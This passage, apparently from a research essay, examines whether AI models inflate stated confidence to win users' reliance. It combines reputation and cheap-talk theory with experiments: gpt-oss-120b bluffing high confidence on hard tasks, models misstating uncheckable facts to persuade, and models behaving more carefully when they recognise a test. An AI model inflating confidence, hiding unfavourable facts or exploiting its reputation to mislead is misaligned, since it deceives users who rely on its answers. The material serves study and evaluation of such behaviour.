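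Training for calibration only partly carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, but a gap between confidence and accuracy remained.

A new version of a model may need a new record even if the questions stay the same. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) finds that trained confidence estimates can depend on features of the model snapshot they were trained on. Training on several snapshots reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A newer version also isn't necessarily a better forecaster. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, but on geopolitics the score worsened from 0.102 to 0.229. That category had only 34 questions, so the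 size of the change is uncertain, but a user who had chosen Opus 4.1 for its record on geopolitics would have had little reason to trust Opus 4.6 as much.

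## Whether the wish to keep a good reputation restrains inflation

A calibration test needs someone to compare an AI's stated confidence with how often it is right. Most users just form an opinion of the AI from the answers they happen to have checked, and rely on it more or less as that opinion changes. An AI that gains from their reliance can therefore lose by overstating its confidence, even if nobody scores it. How much this encourages honesty depends on what users are trying to find out about the AI and what they can observe.

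### Building up trust and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) supports the hope that reputation can restrain inflation, at least temporarily. In its model, a listener has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. Promises don't help her decide, because an enemy would make the same promises as a friend. An adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while. The enemy builds up the listener's belief that it is a friend, then lies when a lie is worth more than the trust it will destroy.

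Suppose an AI advises a user on two matters and knows the right choice in each. A friendly AI always recommends the right choice. A hostile one gains 1 if the user follows bad advice on the first matter and 5 if she follows bad advice on the second, more important one. She follows advice only if it is at least 70% likely to be sound. She finds out afterwards whether it was, and never again trusts an AI that has misled her.

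Suppose an AI advises a user on two matters, the second more important than the first. If she thinks 80% of AIs are friendly, she is willing to follow advice on the second matter even if hostile AIs always behave well on the first. Hostile AIs therefore behave well on the first matter and lie on the second. Their good behavior doesn't help her distinguish them from friendly AIs, which behave the same way on the first matter.

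If she thinks only half of AIs are friendly, that plan fails. If every hostile AI told the truth on the first matter, she would still be only 50% sure that the AI was friendly when the second arose, and she would ignore its advice. In equilibrium, hostile AIs lie on the first matter four times out of seven. A good record raises her trust only because those lies have exposed many hostile AIs, so an AI that has told the truth is 70% likely to be friendly. She then follows its second recommendation one time in five, which makes a hostile AI indifferent between gaining 1 now and a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 later.

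Confidence statements are harder to police than this, because one wrong answer doesn't prove that the AI lied. In the running example, an honest AI's "90%" answers are wrong 10% of the time, while those of an AI that always says "90%" are wrong 35% of the time. A user who initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be either, and looks only at whether its answers are right, would give it a 22% chance of being honest after one wrong answer. About four right answers would bring her estimate back to 50%. An AI can therefore overstate its confidence now and then and rebuild its reputation in between. Morris (1997) similarly describes the bad adviser in Sobel's model, and in a later one by Benabou and Laroque, as sometimes telling the truth to invest in its reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it.

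Morris focuses on the good adviser, whom those models assume to be truthful. A social scientist who isn't racist, for example, may have honest advice on one issue that many racists would also give. Giving it would make the policy maker more suspicious of her and less willing to listen later, so she may withhold it for the policy maker's own good. An honest AI among others that inflate their confidence is in a similar position. Each "90%" makes it look a little more like them, so it may say "40%" about an answer it is sure of in order to be believed on a later question. Morris finds that the good adviser can be truthful if the present decision is important enough, but that her advice conveys no information if the decision matters too little.

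This problem arises because the bad adviser leans in a known direction. When the bad adviser has different aims from the listener but no particular lean, Morris finds that telling the truth helps a good adviser's reputation. Inflating confidence is a known lean, so concern for reputation could make honest AIs too cautious as well as making AIs that inflate their confidence more careful.

### Wanting to look well informed

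An AI company may care more that its model seems knowledgeable than that it seems friendly. According to *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), wanting to seem knowledgeable generally doesn't lead to honesty, even when statements can later be checked against the truth. In the paper, an expert receives private information, whose quality depends on his ability, and sends a report. He has no stake in what the listener does. An evaluator later learns the truth and uses it, together with the report, to judge the expert's ability.

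To apply their simplest case, suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and has an internal check that labels each answer right or wrong. The check is correct 70% of the time on average, and a better AI has a better check. The user wants to know how good the check is, so the AI looks best when its verdict matches the outcome. Now suppose the check says an answer is wrong. The chance that the answer is right is still

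0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%,

so the AI is more likely to look good if it says "right". It therefore says "right" every time, and its statements carry no information, although the user checks every one of them.

Relying on every answer earns her 1.00 points per question with the running example's payoffs. If the AI reported its check honestly, she would rely only on the answers that passed, which are right 90% of the time, and earn 1.26 points per question.

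Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition, honesty is an equilibrium for a check of this quality only if the AI's overall accuracy is between 30% and 70%. In the running example, the AI is 65% accurate, so an answer that failed the check would be only 44% likely to be right, and the AI would do best to admit it. This kind of reputation therefore stops protecting users once the AI's accuracy rises above 70%.

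Even in the middle range, the expert is honest only because he has just two possible reports, which makes a small temptation to lie not worth acting on. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when the expert's information is continuous, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. Suppose the evaluator believes every report and judges the expert by how close the report comes to the truth. Everyone expects a value of about 50, and the expert's private reading is 90. He knows that a reading this extreme is probably partly due to chance. If the reading deserves half the weight, his best estimate is 70, and he will look more able if he claims his reading was 70. An evaluator who understands this can't take reports literally. In the standard version of this example, with normally distributed quantities, there is always an equilibrium in which the expert says only whether his reading was above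 or below what everyone expected.

In one special case relevant to AI, the expert's information is either perfect or pure noise, and he can't tell which. He does best to report it as it is, because any other precise answer is certain to be wrong. A model that either remembers a date or makes one up is in a similar position. It has no reputational reason to alter the date, but this result doesn't cover how sure it will claim to be.

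How experts distort their reports to look able depends on whether they know their own ability and how the evaluator interprets what they say. Experts who don't know their ability shade their reported readings towards what is expected. Abler experts hold more extreme beliefs, so experts who know their ability want to exaggerate if the evaluator takes their stated beliefs literally. A confidence percentage is a stated belief, so an AI with some idea of its own ability seems closer to the second case, where the wish to look able leads to inflation.

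### Getting an expert to say "I don't know"

Reputation seems least likely to restrain inflation when an expert has no information, because incompetent experts are in that position most often and other experts don't want to look incompetent. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, ask what a listener could check afterwards that would make it worthwhile for an expert to admit ignorance.

In their model, an expert is either competent or incompetent, and a question is either answerable or not. Unanswerable questions include who will win a very close election, or how customers would respond to a new price when the available data can't show it. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it isn't. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable. The expert then answers or says "I don't know". In the simplest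 version, he cares only about how competent the listener will think he is.

Suppose half of experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If every uninformed expert admitted ignorance, 37.5% of those saying "I don't know" would be competent, so a listener would put the chance that any one of them is competent at 37.5%. If one of them guessed instead and the listener checked the answer, he would have a 50% chance of being right, in which case the listener would be certain he was competent.

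A wrong guess harms the expert's reputation no more than saying "I don't know", since both show that he was uninformed. A competent expert with an unanswerable question has the same reasons to guess as an incompetent one, so the listener has no reason to think worse of him for guessing. She should again consider him 37.5% likely to be competent. Her estimate therefore averages 69% if he guesses, against 37.5% if he is honest, so no uninformed expert ever says "I don't know".

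Part of this argument depends on Backus and Little's choice of equilibrium, in which the listener can't draw conclusions from differences that don't affect the expert's payoff. Without that restriction, the listener could threaten to treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, and honesty would sometimes be possible. Backus and Little consider this threat not credible, like a threat to harm oneself. The expert can also be honest if she cares enough about the decision itself, as in the case for shared interests.

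Checking whether the question was answerable changes the result, because it gives competent and incompetent experts different incentives. A competent expert with an unanswerable question knows the check will show that nobody could have known the answer, which excuses him if he admits he doesn't know and exposes him if he guesses. An incompetent expert doesn't know what the check will show. The table shows how competent an uninformed expert can expect to look in the same example, if others are honest and the listener assumes that anyone she catches guessing is incompetent.

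| What the listener checks | Expert | Says "I don't know" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Either kind | 37.5% | 69% |
| Whether it was answerable | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| Whether it was answerable | Incompetent | 30% | 40% |
| Both | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| Both | Incompetent | 30% | 20% |

With both checks, everyone is honest. With only the answerability check, incompetent experts would gain by guessing if nobody else did, and in equilibrium they guess a fifth of the time. (Experts must also care at least slightly about the decision, or those who know the answer have no reason to reveal it.)

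A tester could use this on an AI by mixing in questions that have no discoverable answer, such as a request to estimate an effect from data that can't identify it. Backus and Little suggest that other experts can judge whether a question was answerable without answering it. Outside a test, a specialist or a second model could do this for an AI by reading the question and the available evidence. The user then doesn't have to wait for the outcome, which is useful for something like pension advice.

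The method works best when many questions are unanswerable. With both checks, full honesty requires the share of answerable questions to be at most *c*/(*c* + *g*), where *c* is the share of competent experts and *g* is the chance that the best guess is right. In a model with two possible answers, *g* is at least one half, so the limit is at most two thirds. Most questions people ask an assistant probably have an answer, so an incompetent AI would still have an incentive to bluff, although a competent one would not. Questions with many possible answers should help, because a guess is less likely to be right.

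### When honesty and ability are both in doubt

A user usually doesn't know how honest or capable an AI is, and she finds out whether its answer was right only if she uses it. Arghal and colleagues combine these features in the Confidence Game. The user either delegates a task to the AI or does it herself, in which case she learns nothing about how the AI would have done. An honest AI reports its true chance of success, while a strategic AI reports whatever brings in the most fees over two rounds. The strategic AI collects a fee for each task the user delegates, even if it fails.

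The running example fits their model if relying on an answer takes the place of delegating a task. Suppose that 60% of the questions a more capable AI faces are easy, compared with 40% for a weaker one, and that the two kinds of AI are equally common. As before, the AI's answers are either 90% or 40% likely to be right, and the user needs a 70% chance of a right answer to rely on it.

Honest reporting by every AI is not an equilibrium. If the user expected it, she would assume that every "90%" came from an easy question. Hearing "90%" would raise her belief that the AI is the abler kind from 50% to 60%, and a wrong answer wouldn't change that belief, because she would expect one in ten such answers to be wrong from either kind of AI. An AI with a hard question could then say "90%" and collect the fee, and she would blame a wrong answer on bad luck. A lie would therefore do less damage to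 the AI's reputation when she believes more firmly in its honesty.

This user reasons correctly from her belief but never tests it. A listener who tallied the AI's right and wrong answers, as in a calibration test, would eventually notice that too many "90%" answers were wrong, whatever she had assumed about the AI. The result therefore describes what reputation alone can achieve when people judge each failure separately.

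Suppose instead that she thinks 80% of AIs are honest and the rest say "90%" every time. The table shows what she believes after one round.

| What she sees | Chance that the AI is honest | Chance that it is the abler kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 50% |
| "90%", and the answer is right | 73% | 58% |
| "90%", and the answer is wrong | 36% | 49% |
| "40%" | 100% | 40% |

An AI that says "90%" and answers correctly looks more able but less honest, because AIs that inflate their confidence say "90%" more often than honest ones do. It can improve its reputation for honesty only by admitting doubt, which makes it look less able.

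### How much a strategic AI inflates

In the last round, nothing restrains a strategic AI, and it says "90%" to everything if the user is listening. She still relies on such answers if she thinks at least a third of AIs are honest. What the AI does in the first round depends on whether its reputation would stay above that level. Arghal and colleagues' formulas give these ranges for the example:

- If she thinks the AI is more than 79% likely to be honest, she will rely on it again even after a failure. The AI inflates on every hard question, however much it cares about the future.
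- Between 39% and 79%, one failure ends her trust but a success preserves it. A hard question stated at "90%" fails 60% of the time, so the AI always inflates if the present fee is worth more to it than 60% of the next one. A more patient AI inflates only sometimes.
- Between 33% and 39%, even a success loses her trust, because the "90%" itself counts against the AI. It always inflates only if the present fee is worth more than the next one.

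A patient AI in the middle range can't stop inflating entirely, because the user would then put failures down to bad luck again and inflating would carry no penalty. It inflates just often enough that one failure leaves her undecided about relying on it again. Making the AI still more patient changes only how often she forgives a failure, not how often it inflates. For example, if the present fee is worth 30% of the next one, she forgives a failure half the time.

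The next table shows how often a strategic AI states "90%" on a hard question in the first round, and how many points the user then earns per question on average if she is right about the share of honest AIs. She would average 1 point if every AI stated its confidence honestly.

| Share of honest AIs | Inflation: impatient AI | Inflation: patient AI | User earns: impatient AI | User earns: patient AI |
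|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 8% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 100% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 100% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 100% | 56% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Reputation strongly restrains a patient AI from inflating its confidence when trust is low, but has no effect when trust is high. Between these levels of trust, a user with a patient AI earns less in the first round as honest AIs become more common, because the remaining strategic AIs exploit the reputation that the honest ones create.

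### When an AI hides what it knows

A strategic AI may also understate its confidence. This might help it avoid scrutiny, since a user who doesn't rely on an answer never sees it fail. Arghal and colleagues describe related models. In one, an expert too often advises against acting because inaction reveals less about him. In another, by Ely and Välimäki, a mechanic's wish to look honest can lead customers to stop hiring mechanics.

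Understating is rarer in the Confidence Game because it loses the AI a fee. It benefits the AI only if the user reads the statements backwards, treating "40%" as at least as good a sign as "90%". Honest AIs always say "90%" on easy questions, so strategic AIs have to outnumber them to reverse the meaning. If 30% of AIs are honest, for instance, the strategic ones would have to say "40%" on every easy question and "90%" on at least 43% of hard ones. Understating therefore never occurs without overstating, and never when the user thinks an AI is more likely than not to be honest. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' experiments hardly ever understated.

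### What the model leaves out

With only two rounds, the range in which the AI inflates freely is probably too wide. An AI whose reputation starts at 80% falls to 36% after one failure. In the model, it can go on because only one round is left, but in a longer relationship it would have much less room for a second failure. Arghal and colleagues suggest treating the second round as everything that comes later, which keeps the trade-off between the present fee and future trust but hides this gradual loss.

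The user in the model also looks only one step ahead, so she never relies on a doubtful answer just to find out how good the AI is. If she did, she would learn more, and the AI would find it harder to avoid discovery. But she knows more than real users do. She knows what "90%" and "40%" would mean from an honest AI and how common each type of AI is, and she learns for certain whether an answer she used was right.

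Arghal and colleagues also limit their analysis to equilibria in which behavior depends on the past only through the AI's current reputation, abler and weaker strategic AIs follow the same rule, and the two sides don't settle on a pattern in the last round when another would be better for both. The last restriction rules out a user who punishes an AI by refusing help that would still benefit her. Allowing such refusals wouldn't restore honesty in any useful sense, because truthful reporting could then be an equilibrium only where the reports didn't affect the AI's earnings.

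### Whose reputation it is

All of these models have one adviser with one reputation, whereas a commercial assistant speaks to millions of people and its developer replaces the underlying model within months. Arghal and colleagues note that the single user in their model can represent a large number of anonymous users, but only if those users all have the same public information.

If users did share what they saw, inflation would be easy to detect. For an AI that says "90%" every time and is right 65% of the time, about twenty checked answers would typically put the odds at nearly 100 to 1 against its being honest. But a user who checks three answers by herself has a 27% chance of finding all three right, and she will then trust the AI more than before. Among millions of users who check separately, many will therefore think too well of the AI and keep trusting it. A company that runs an assistant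 on thousands of customer requests and records the results can punish inflation much more easily than thousands of people who each ask one question.

If users trust a particular version of a model, that version's reputation matters little in the weeks before it is replaced. If they trust the developer instead, the developer has a lasting reason to protect its reputation, but a new release also offers it a fresh start. Users can't easily tell whether the failures they remember still apply, and the developer can say that the new version has fixed them. A developer with a good reputation might then be back in the range where one failure does it no harm.

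The developer is also the only party that looks ahead in the way these theories require. A subscriber who will ask a thousand more questions is worth far more to it than getting a user to rely on one more answer today, so it is very patient in the Confidence Game's sense. The model's behavior, however, comes from training, which usually rewards each answer or conversation as it ends, regardless of whether the user returns next month. If such training rewards reliance at all, it produces the impatient AI in the table, whatever the developer would prefer. The developer's concern for its reputation can restrain inflation only if the developer measures the inflation and trains the model against it. The developer has reason to pay for that only where customers would otherwise notice the inflation.

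## Whether AI models inflate their confidence when being relied on pays

To test their theory, Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, play the AI in the Confidence Game. They told it whether each task was easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and it could report either figure. The user paid the model a fee of 0.10 if she delegated the task. A finished task was worth 1 to her and doing it herself cost her 0.50, so delegating made sense only if the chance of success was above 60%.

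The experimenters varied how honest and capable the user thought the model was, and how much the first of the two rounds counted towards the model's payoff. In each of the 100 resulting settings, the model made 20 reports on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones.

The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 settings, and its highest rate in any setting was 90%. At these rates, the user in the running example would earn 0.14 points per question instead of 1. Answers marked "90%" would be right 72% of the time, so relying on them would still be her best choice, and knowing these rates would not earn her more points.

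The model also bluffed more when the first round made up a larger share of its payoff. When one failure would end the user's trust, it bluffed on about 57% of hard tasks if that share was 45% or less, and on 69% if it was 65%. The theory predicts a rise in this case. But the rate also rose, from 59% to 75%, when the user's trust would survive a failure. The theory predicts no rise there, because it predicts that the AI always bluffs.

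The model seems to have bluffed less than the theory predicted because it wrongly predicted how the user would respond. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When the next fee was guaranteed, it expected to earn less than half of it. Its reports were consistent with these forecasts: when they favoured one report over the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. However, it gave the forecasts and the report in the same response, so it may have fitted one to the other.

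### The same model on real questions

In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues did not tell the model its chances. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some of them several times, and stated its confidence in each answer, once after a plain request and once as a player in the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
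| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers stated at 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which the experimenters could not explain. They shortened the game prompt, lifted a length limit and removed the instruction to reason about the user, but accuracy still fell each time.

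The loss of discrimination matters more to a user. In the game, the model stated 100% confidence in 56% of its reports. With the running example's payoffs, a user who relied on every answer with a stated confidence of at least 90% would earn 1.68 points per answer using the plain reports and 0.40 using those from the game.

The increases were largest on answers the model was unsure of. In 65% of the cases where it stated confidence below 60% outside the game, it stated 60% or higher in the game. Some of those increases may be due to chance, since a model's stated confidence varies when the same question is repeated, and the experimenters selected these questions because the model's initial confidence was low.

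### How much the user loses

Arghal and colleagues then estimated how much a user would lose because of the reports in the first experiment. They measured this loss as a share of the gains from delegation, which they defined as the difference between what she would earn with a perfectly honest AI and what she would earn by doing every task herself. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of those gains. If she knows exactly how often the model bluffs, she still loses about 48% of the gains, or 71% of the original loss, because the model gives the same report for easy and hard tasks. Knowing how often it bluffs therefore saves her about 20% of the gains.

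Knowing how often strategic AIs bluff helps a user least when her trust is high. If she thinks 10% of AIs are honest, 59% of the loss is unrecoverable even with this knowledge, and if she thinks 90% are honest, 95% is. A trusting user who knew the bluffing rate would still mostly delegate when an AI reports high confidence.

These percentages depend on several assumptions. The estimate covers two rounds, but the experiment measured only the first. For the second, the estimate assumes that a strategic AI always reports high confidence. Two thirds of the credulous user's loss comes from the second round, and in the first she loses a little under half of the gains. The estimate also assumes that she is right about how many AIs are honest. If no AIs are honest, her loss ranges from 36% of the gains when every AI is the abler kind to 562% when none is, and she would do better without the AI unless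 at least 64% of AIs are the abler kind.

### What the instructions asked for

Arghal and colleagues told the model that it was a "STRATEGIC" agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should choose its report to maximise its payoff. The mathematics prompt had similar instructions. Arghal and colleagues describe no version that asked for honesty or left the goal out. The experiments therefore show that the model will inflate its confidence when given that goal and permission to mislead, but not that it would do so in ordinary use.

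Smaller changes to the prompt also had large effects. The rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt, which explained the game differently or asked the model to work out different things first. The main results use the version with the lowest rate. According to the paper, a company could push the rate either way with background instructions that users never see.

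### Models that announce their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues compared the behaviour of eight language models with Crawford and Sobel's predictions. Four were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o, and four were newer ones that reason before answering, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model was given a number between 0 and 1 and sent one short message to a receiver who wanted to choose that number. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver's choice was higher by *b*. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its payoff, and one said that honest communication was important. Including later extensions, the study collected 39,569 messages.

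The table compares how much the messages revealed with the most they could reveal in equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the exact number). It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often.

| *b* | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

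With no conflict of interest, the models stated the number exactly. With a conflict, they mostly added *b* to it, and the prompt about honesty made almost no difference. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of messages across the three prompts were within 0.002 of the number plus *b*.

Adding exactly *b* is the best message for an audience that believes everything it is told. But the models might also have meant the number as a suggestion about what to choose, since most messages were just a number with no claim attached.

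The reasoning models could follow the equilibrium when told how many statements it contains. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named one of the correct ranges in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four chat models almost never did. Without the hint, no model used the ranges. Using them would not have helped the models, because the study scored messages with a statistical receiver that had already learned each model's bias and subtracted it. Against such a receiver, vague ranges only add error, and the hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness is an advantage.

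The results depended heavily on how the receiver interpreted messages. A receiver that used their general meaning but ignored the numerical values misclassified nearly complete revelation as babbling.

### When claims can't be checked

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied how models behave when a listener can check some claims but not others. One model, the sender, was given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each rated from 0 to 4. It wrote a short statement and chose which facts to state, with a small penalty for each one. A second model could accept a penalty to check a few claims, and then estimated the rating of every fact. The sender was rewarded for accurate estimates of some facts and for high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicted a claim, the sender lost its whole reward for persuasion.

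Half of the facts were impossible to check. The table shows how far five senders misstated checkable and uncheckable facts in the smaller game. The figures are averaged over 90 rounds with each receiver and weighted by how much each fact mattered to the sender's payoff. Zero means no misstatement.

| Sender | Checkable facts | Uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 |
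| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. Under cheap talk, where claims cost nothing and the receiver could check none of them, both kinds of misstatement rose sharply. When the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing values and instead left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate under cheap talk, where the receiver also disbelieved more true claims.

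A confidence statement resembles the uncheckable facts, so the result fits the sceptic's case. But it comes from a single pair of models, and the cheap-talk version removed both the checks and the cost of making claims. Mahmud and colleagues also told senders that they must communicate persuasively to maximise their payoff. GPT-4.1 mini had the same instructions and misstated nothing in either size of game, although it earned less as a sender than Grok. Models evidently differ a good deal in how they respond to an incentive.

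### Overconfidence without a payoff

Models also overstate their confidence when nobody mentions a reward. Much of this overconfidence appears during instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to answer requests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three small models before and after this training on three sets of questions. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons. On school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%.

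Before tuning, the models often stated too little confidence, and the calibration error of their statements fell in six of the nine comparisons as their stated confidence rose. But two of the tuned models stated nearly the same confidence whatever the subject.

| Questions | Llama: accuracy / stated confidence | Mistral: accuracy / stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% / 90% | 83% / 94% |
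| Common sense | 76% / 91% | 69% / 92% |
| Academic subjects | 68% / 92% | 60% / 92% |

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that tuning also made six open models of different sizes less calibrated, whether confidence was measured from internal probabilities or by asking the models. They then presented the same answer to each tuned model either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models stated 18 points more confidence on average when the answer appeared to be their own, and the gap was 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "high" and "very high". A salesperson would also favour their own answers, but the experiment did not reward the models for doing so.

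*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in older models. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry fell from 48.5 points to 16.1 when it estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, separately from answering them. The models were more confident when asked to answer as an expert and less confident when asked to answer as a layman, though their accuracy was similar. Xu and colleagues suggest that some models default to a standard level of confidence that has little to do with the question.

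Measurements inside models fit this explanation. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation to a small group of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration.

Why tuning has this effect is less clear. Leng and colleagues found that reward models score confident answers higher, which suggests one cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe another, proposed by Xiao and colleagues: training on human preferences makes a model neglect alternative answers. But comparing a model before and after all its tuning can't separate the effect of ratings from the effect of the example answers it learned to imitate. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuned models became overconfident even in languages absent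 from the tuning data, without performing any better. Some overconfidence may therefore spread as a side effect of tuning, even if raters didn't reward it.

### LifeEval and the size of the discount

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to measure how confidence responds to difficulty alone. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability, so researchers don't have to estimate it from right and wrong answers.

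For the one-year range, the eleven models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. For the twenty-year range, it averaged 80.5%, while the real chance was 92.0%. Correcting the first figure means subtracting 24.6 points and correcting the second means adding 11.5, so no constant discount would correct both.

Models that reason before answering stated their confidence much more accurately than chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for chat models. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. A user who knew the pattern could correct the reasoning models' statements almost perfectly, but not the chat models'.

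### Habit or response to incentives

A fixed habit of overstating confidence seems easier to correct for than a response to incentives only if it adds the same amount to every statement, so that a user can learn the discount once and keep using it. The tuned Llama model states about 91% confidence on every subject, so a user would have to subtract 8 points for school science and 23 for academic subjects, and a discount would not help her tell its good answers from its bad ones. The response to incentives that Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured is the clearest case of a constant addition, and a user who knows *b* can undo it completely.

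Why an assistant is overconfident matters when the stakes change. If overconfidence is only a habit, the assistant will sound equally sure whether or not its operator earns a commission on what it recommends. If overconfidence responds to incentives, users who learned from homework questions how much to discount the assistant's confidence will discount it too little when they ask about insurance that earns the operator a commission.

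Gpt-oss-120b was overconfident by 9.6 points before any prompt mentioned a game, so habit or poor self-knowledge accounts for half of its overconfidence in the game. The game also changed its stated confidence, which rose by 3.5 points on average and separated right answers from wrong ones half as well. For ordinary conversations, where no prompt mentions a payoff, the evidence for habit is stronger than the evidence for a motive to win reliance. Such a motive doesn't explain why confidence falls when a model answers as a layman, or why models understate their chances of being right on easy questions.

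If raters reward confident answers, training may also teach a model to sound sure everywhere, even when nothing is at stake. This habit may vary between users. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that training on human ratings can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with what the user already believes. That adjustment could win users' reliance even if nobody told the model it would be rewarded for it. Developers can also train such habits away to some extent, as Wang and colleagues did by teaching models to use the whole confidence scale before scoring their confidence.

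### What supports each view

Two results best support the view that confidence statements are uninformative. In the game with gpt-oss-120b, most of the loss was information that no reader could recover, and misstatement rose when Mahmud and colleagues removed all checks. Neither result shows complete pooling. Even in the game, the model's confidence was 14 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

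Every model was exactly honest when *b* was zero, and informativeness fell steadily as *b* grew, which fits the shared-interests view. Reasoning models' good calibration on LifeEval also fits, since nothing there rewarded them for overstating their confidence. However, the theory also predicts that models will switch to coarse phrases when interests diverge, and they did not.

The view that confidence is inflated but readable predicts the constant addition of *b* when the audience is credulous. This prediction has less support from statements about a model's own answers, where inflation was largest on doubtful questions and many reports were at 100%.

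### A test on deployed assistants

All three experiments with payoffs told the model what it would gain. A test of deployed assistants should vary who gains from reliance without telling the assistant to pursue that gain. Testers could let an assistant answer a question, copy the conversation, and ask for its confidence in each copy after different background information. One copy might mention that the operator earns a commission when customers act on answers, another that it refunds customers for wrong ones, and a third some unrelated fact of the same length. Because the answer is already fixed, accuracy can't change as it did in the mathematics experiment. The explanations predict different results when the commission grows:

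| Explanation | Stated confidence | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | No change | No change |
| Empty statements | Moves to the top for every answer | Disappears |
| Shared interests | Little change while refunds outweigh the commission | Little change |
| Inflated but readable | Rises by a similar amount on most answers | Little change |

The test would not need to be large. With 478 questions, Arghal and colleagues could measure a 3.5-point rise in confidence to within about two points.

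Even if the model's confidence doesn't change, training may already have inflated it by rewarding reliance. A developer could test this by rewarding one copy of a model when users accept its answers and another when its answers are right, then comparing their confidence on new questions that mention no payoff. Outsiders could learn something similar by comparing versions of a model from before and after each stage of training, as *Wired for Overconfidence* also recommends, but developers would have to release those versions. The questions should look like ordinary requests, because a model that recognises a test may state its confidence more carefully than it does with customers.
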